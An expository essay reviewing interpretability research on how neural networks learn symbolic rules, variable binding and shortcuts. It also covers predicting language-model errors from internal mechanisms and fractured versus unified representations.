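Li and Webb tested for shortcuts like this by reversing the roles, so that tokens that had always filled role A now filled role B. With a vocabulary of 100, models trained on fully tied tokens failed, while models trained on untied tokens passed. With larger vocabularies, models passed even if every token had been tied to a role. This is probably because the shortcut requires learning each token's role separately, which takes more training as the vocabulary grows, while learning to compare two tokens doesn't.

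Under Chang and colleagues' definition of pattern matching, fully tied training data doesn't cover the reversed prompts, because no training example put a first-half token in role B. Success on them is therefore evidence of something more general than exchanging familiar fragments. But it doesn't prove that the model compares tokens. The right answer always comes from the same half of the vocabulary as the third token, both in training and after the reversal, so a model could pass by matching halves.

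Two details weaken the comparisons in the table. Li and Webb measured the flip rates for tied tokens on the reversed prompts, where the models with many tied tokens were failing, so the low flip rate and the low accuracy are not independent evidence. The ten rules were five-item patterns, such as ABCBA, whereas the two rules were the usual ABA and ABB, so the longer patterns could explain part of the jump from 5% to 95%.

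### The same result without attention

Yang and colleagues had suggested that the transformer's design helps it process symbols, partly because it keeps queries and keys separate from values. Li and Webb removed this separation in one set of models. In another set, they replaced the inner product of query and key with a small network, and in a third, they gave each text position its own MLP weights. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the flip rate averaged about 90% for the models without the inner product and 100% for the other two sets.

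They then trained a plain MLP, which has no attention and reads the whole prompt as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. Tied tokens and small vocabularies had much the same effect on it as on the transformers. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

So none of these features of the transformer is necessary for this task. But each item in an ABA prompt is always in the same position, which suits a network with fixed connections from each position. In ordinary text, the two items a model has to compare can be anywhere, so attention may matter much more.

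A model can also have a high flip rate without the whole mechanism that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B. Li and Webb's transformers had three symbol abstraction heads, all in one early layer, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the models stored the two items of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position. Later layers rotated these subspaces, depending on the rule, to put the right item where the output step would read it.

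Li and Webb used a probe to show the change from layer to layer. They used the same two tokens in every unfinished example and trained the probe to pick out the right answer on ABA prompts, where it is always the item in role A. They then applied the probe to ABB prompts, where the item in role A is wrong. In the first five layers, the probe still always picked the item in role A, but in the last five it always picked the right answer. The early layers therefore represent roles, and the late layers represent the answer.

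They suspect that the missing heads form only when the rules are more varied and harder to infer. The state they swapped has to distinguish only two possibilities, far fewer than a general system of variables would have to distinguish.

They found that diversity had a similar effect in a task that requires binding tags. The task is like answering "tall" after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", but with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. Swapping the tags changed the answer in 100% of cases when each token could be either an entity or an attribute, but in 44% when some tokens were always entities and the rest always attributes.

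### Generalising first or memorising first

With vocabularies of 50 and 100, the models first solved the task without a state for the rule that the researchers could swap. Li and Webb continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, and the flip rate then rose sharply. (This may be why the table has 98% for untied tokens but 5% for two rules, although both figures seem to come from models with 100 tokens. The 5% is from the moment when the models first became accurate.)

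The late change resembles the one in the small network for modular addition, except that here the early solution already worked on new prompts, so accuracy did not reveal the internal change. The explanation must also differ, because Nanda and colleagues attributed the fading of memorised sums to weight decay, and Li and Webb trained without it.

Smaller models can learn the general mechanism more directly. With a vocabulary of 50, a two-layer transformer with half a million weights had a flip rate of 96% by the time it became accurate. The standard model became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate was still 0% at that point and took about 6.5 times as long to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the statistical solution.

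Wang and colleagues found the opposite order in a second experiment with artificial languages. Each sentence had one word from each of the classes A to E, in that order, plus a U word at the beginning or end. Ten words per class gave two million possible sentences. The models trained on half of the possible ABCDE combinations. A model that had learned only the grammar would give every sentence the same probability, whether or not it had occurred in training.

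Early in training, the probabilities of familiar and new sentences rose together towards that level. In the smallest model they stayed close to it. In the largest, with four layers, familiar sentences later became more probable than the grammar justifies and new ones much less probable. By the end, this model gave almost every familiar test sentence a higher probability than almost every new one.

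Networks therefore don't memorise and generalise in a fixed order. The word classes in Wang and colleagues' language are easy to learn from simple counts, but such counts don't help with sums modulo 113, which may be why memorising came first on the sums. Wang and colleagues also used no weight decay, so nothing in their training discouraged memorising later. In both their result and Li and Webb's, extra capacity made the less general solution more available.

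### Following chains of assignments

A general mechanism can also form without displacing an earlier shortcut. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 38 million weights on short programs. In a shortened example, the model is given "k=2", "j=k", "w=j" and asked for the value of w. To answer 2, it has to trace w to j and j to k. The real programs had 16 assignments, with chains of up to four steps and other chains as distractions.

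For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because the model began answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because the procedure that generated the programs favoured long chains, which tend to start near the top. Accuracy began to rise again after about step 14,000 and eventually exceeded 99.9% on new programs.

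Wu and colleagues used activation patching to follow the number through the trained model. They changed the number at the start of the chain, say from 2 to 7, then copied states from the changed run into the original run to see which ones made the model answer 7. When the chain started below the first two lines, the number moved from one assignment in the chain to the next over successive layers. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses a mechanism instead of learning each step separately.

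When the answer was on the first line, the number usually took a different route and reached the end of the prompt by the end of the first layer, so the model hadn't followed the chain. Patches to this shortcut succeeded more than 80% of the time from the early phase until the end of training. The model used the shortcut for the second line only early in training.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the final solution builds on the early heuristics, which is true of the first-line shortcut but not of the other heuristic. The result supports the view that several mechanisms coexist. The chain mechanism has to override the shortcut whenever the first line is irrelevant, but the shortcut was quick and often right, so training could leave it in place.

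It's less clear how general the chain mechanism is. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so none had a chain of more than four steps. The model uses successive layers for successive steps and has only twelve layers, so it would probably fail on long enough chains. In four-step programs, patching traced the number only as far as the second assignment, so the account is incomplete even for chains the model can follow.

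### Predicting which answers are right

Geiger and colleagues proposed that a claim about a network's algorithm should help predict what it does on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took tasks for which researchers had already proposed a mechanism, changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, and tried to predict which individual answers would be correct.

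Their best method is counterfactual simulation. In the task of naming the recipient, the model's mechanism has a variable that records whether the recipient was named first or second. Suppose the model answers a prompt about Juana and Kristi with the first name, "Juana". The researchers copy this variable's value into a prompt about Tom and Ann that the model is known to answer correctly. If "Juana" came from the usual mechanism, the model should now answer "Tom", the first name in the new prompt. They repeat this with several prompts, and the more often the model gives the expected name, the more they expect "Juana" to be right.

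Huang and colleagues compared this with two common methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe on the last token of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and change to the prompt | Model's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
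|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range, another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest in eight of the ten comparisons with changed prompts. The probe's score on price questions fell from 0.955 with unchanged prompts to 0.627 with changed ones, which shows that it relied on something that happened to accompany right answers in familiar prompts. Confidence worked well where the researchers knew little about the mechanism. On unchanged exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785, probably because questions about law and algebra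 share little more than the multiple-choice format.

A model can have a general mechanism for a task and still make mistakes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a mechanism that names recipients almost perfectly in familiar prompts, yet the model got 17% of the prompts with unfamiliar names wrong. The mechanism was still there, but it evidently didn't always determine the answer. Checking whether it determines the answer on a particular input is therefore more useful for prediction than knowing that it exists.

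A state that passes an intervention test on familiar prompts may still be a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly. Huang and colleagues found this for some states in early layers, which had strong and correct effects when swapped. The model probably computes these states correctly even when a later step fails and makes the answer wrong.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

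Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still differ in what they can easily learn next. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour.

One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 variants, picked the most interesting as parents, and got a new generation of slightly altered networks. Over many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel using ordinary gradient descent, and the two skulls look identical.

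Because the input is only a position, each neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while every such change in the trained network only distorts the picture.

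Kumar and colleagues say the bred network comes close to a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and can vary independent features separately. They call the other kind of representation fractured and entangled, and compare it to a program that contains many slightly different copies of the same code. The difference persisted when they used other directions in the network's state and changed many weights together, so it doesn't come just from looking at the wrong directions.

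The example proves that two networks can give the same output for every input and still be organised differently inside. It leaves open whether gradient descent caused the difference, because the networks' histories differed in other ways too. The bred network started small and grew, people chose which variants survived, and symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull. The trained network had only one picture to learn from. Li and Webb used ordinary gradient descent with varied data and obtained states that worked for any token, and Kumar and colleagues wonder whether training on many skulls would unify the representation.

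*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether the difference affects further learning. A simple case is the function y = |x|. A unified network can compute the absolute value once and multiply it by a slope k, so changing one weight changes both sides of the graph together. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a new slope and back, using only positive values of x, and then checked whether the outputs for negative values were still correct. Networks built by hand to respect the symmetry forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and bred picture networks had a similar advantage over trained ones.

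The advantage depends on the new task, because gradient descent can also break the symmetry in the unified network if the new slope is too far from the old one. The test also seems to measure entanglement more than fracture. A network with completely separate weights for the two sides would be fractured, but training it on the positive side would not change its negative side.

### Are language models fractured?

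Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence for this is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts. When the question was about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, its answer was ten each time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but made mistakes in all three attempts to replace every other word in a sentence.

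Such failures could occur because the model has a separate mechanism for each kind of content, or because something else overrides a shared mechanism. For example, if a model replaces "I" with "you" in "I am coming", its knowledge of grammar favours changing "am" too, which the instruction forbids. We can't determine which explanation is right from the outputs alone, and three attempts per prompt are too few to provide much evidence for either.

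GPT-4 no longer had GPT-3's trouble adding animals. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might have acquired a unified way of adding, or just more separate procedures that cover more cases. They are right, but this means failures count as evidence for separate procedures while successes can't count against them. A fair test has to examine the model's internals, for example by altering the mechanism that adds pencils and checking whether the totals for chickens change in the same way.

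The internal evidence so far is mixed. The local rules in Othello-GPT and the arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B look fractured, and Kumar and colleagues cite both studies. But Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same feature for 6 + 9 in very different kinds of text, as they would expect of a unified representation. It remains a conjecture that pervasive fracture limits what language models can learn or invent.

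### From laboratory tasks to ordinary text

Diverse training data favours a general mechanism when the data varies in ways the mechanism should ignore. Li and Webb's most diverse data paired each rule with so many tokens that the tokens didn't help predict the answer. GPT-3 was trained on far more multiplication problems than the number of examples Li and Webb's models needed, but the problems didn't vary enough in size. By the same reasoning, a model trained on ABA patterns with thousands of different tokens may still fail on patterns of an unfamiliar length.

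A network is more likely to learn a heuristic when a simple rule is usually right on the training data, as the first-line shortcut was. It is more likely to memorise when it has spare capacity, is trained on the same examples many times and has no penalty on large weights. When training fits only one narrow target, as with the skull, there may be little pressure on the network to represent a regularity once instead of several times.

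Ordinary text combines these conditions. Names and variables in code occur in so many combinations that a model can hardly predict them well without some way of linking arbitrary items, so large models plausibly learn binding tags and role states. But many words are tied to particular roles, much as Li and Webb's tokens were. The recipient of a gift is usually a person, and "capital of France" is nearly always followed by "Paris". There is no general rule to learn for facts like these, so the best a model can do is store them. Sums of small numbers are also few enough that a collection of special cases can cover most of them. Even on the evidence from small networks, then, we should expect a language model to be organised differently for different tasks.

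The laboratory networks are a poor guide to how these mechanisms develop together. Each learned one or two tasks with exact answers, whereas a language model learns thousands at once with the same weights and then goes through further training of a different kind. A mechanism that needs too many resources for one task might be worthwhile if many tasks can share it, and a late switch after prolonged repetition of one task might never occur in a model that moves on to other text. Pythia-6.9B showed no such switch in its arithmetic. Li and Webb say they don't know how their results extend to large models. But Pythia's saved training stages are openly available, so researchers could measure the flip rate at each stage and see whether role states appear before, with or after the ability to complete the patterns.
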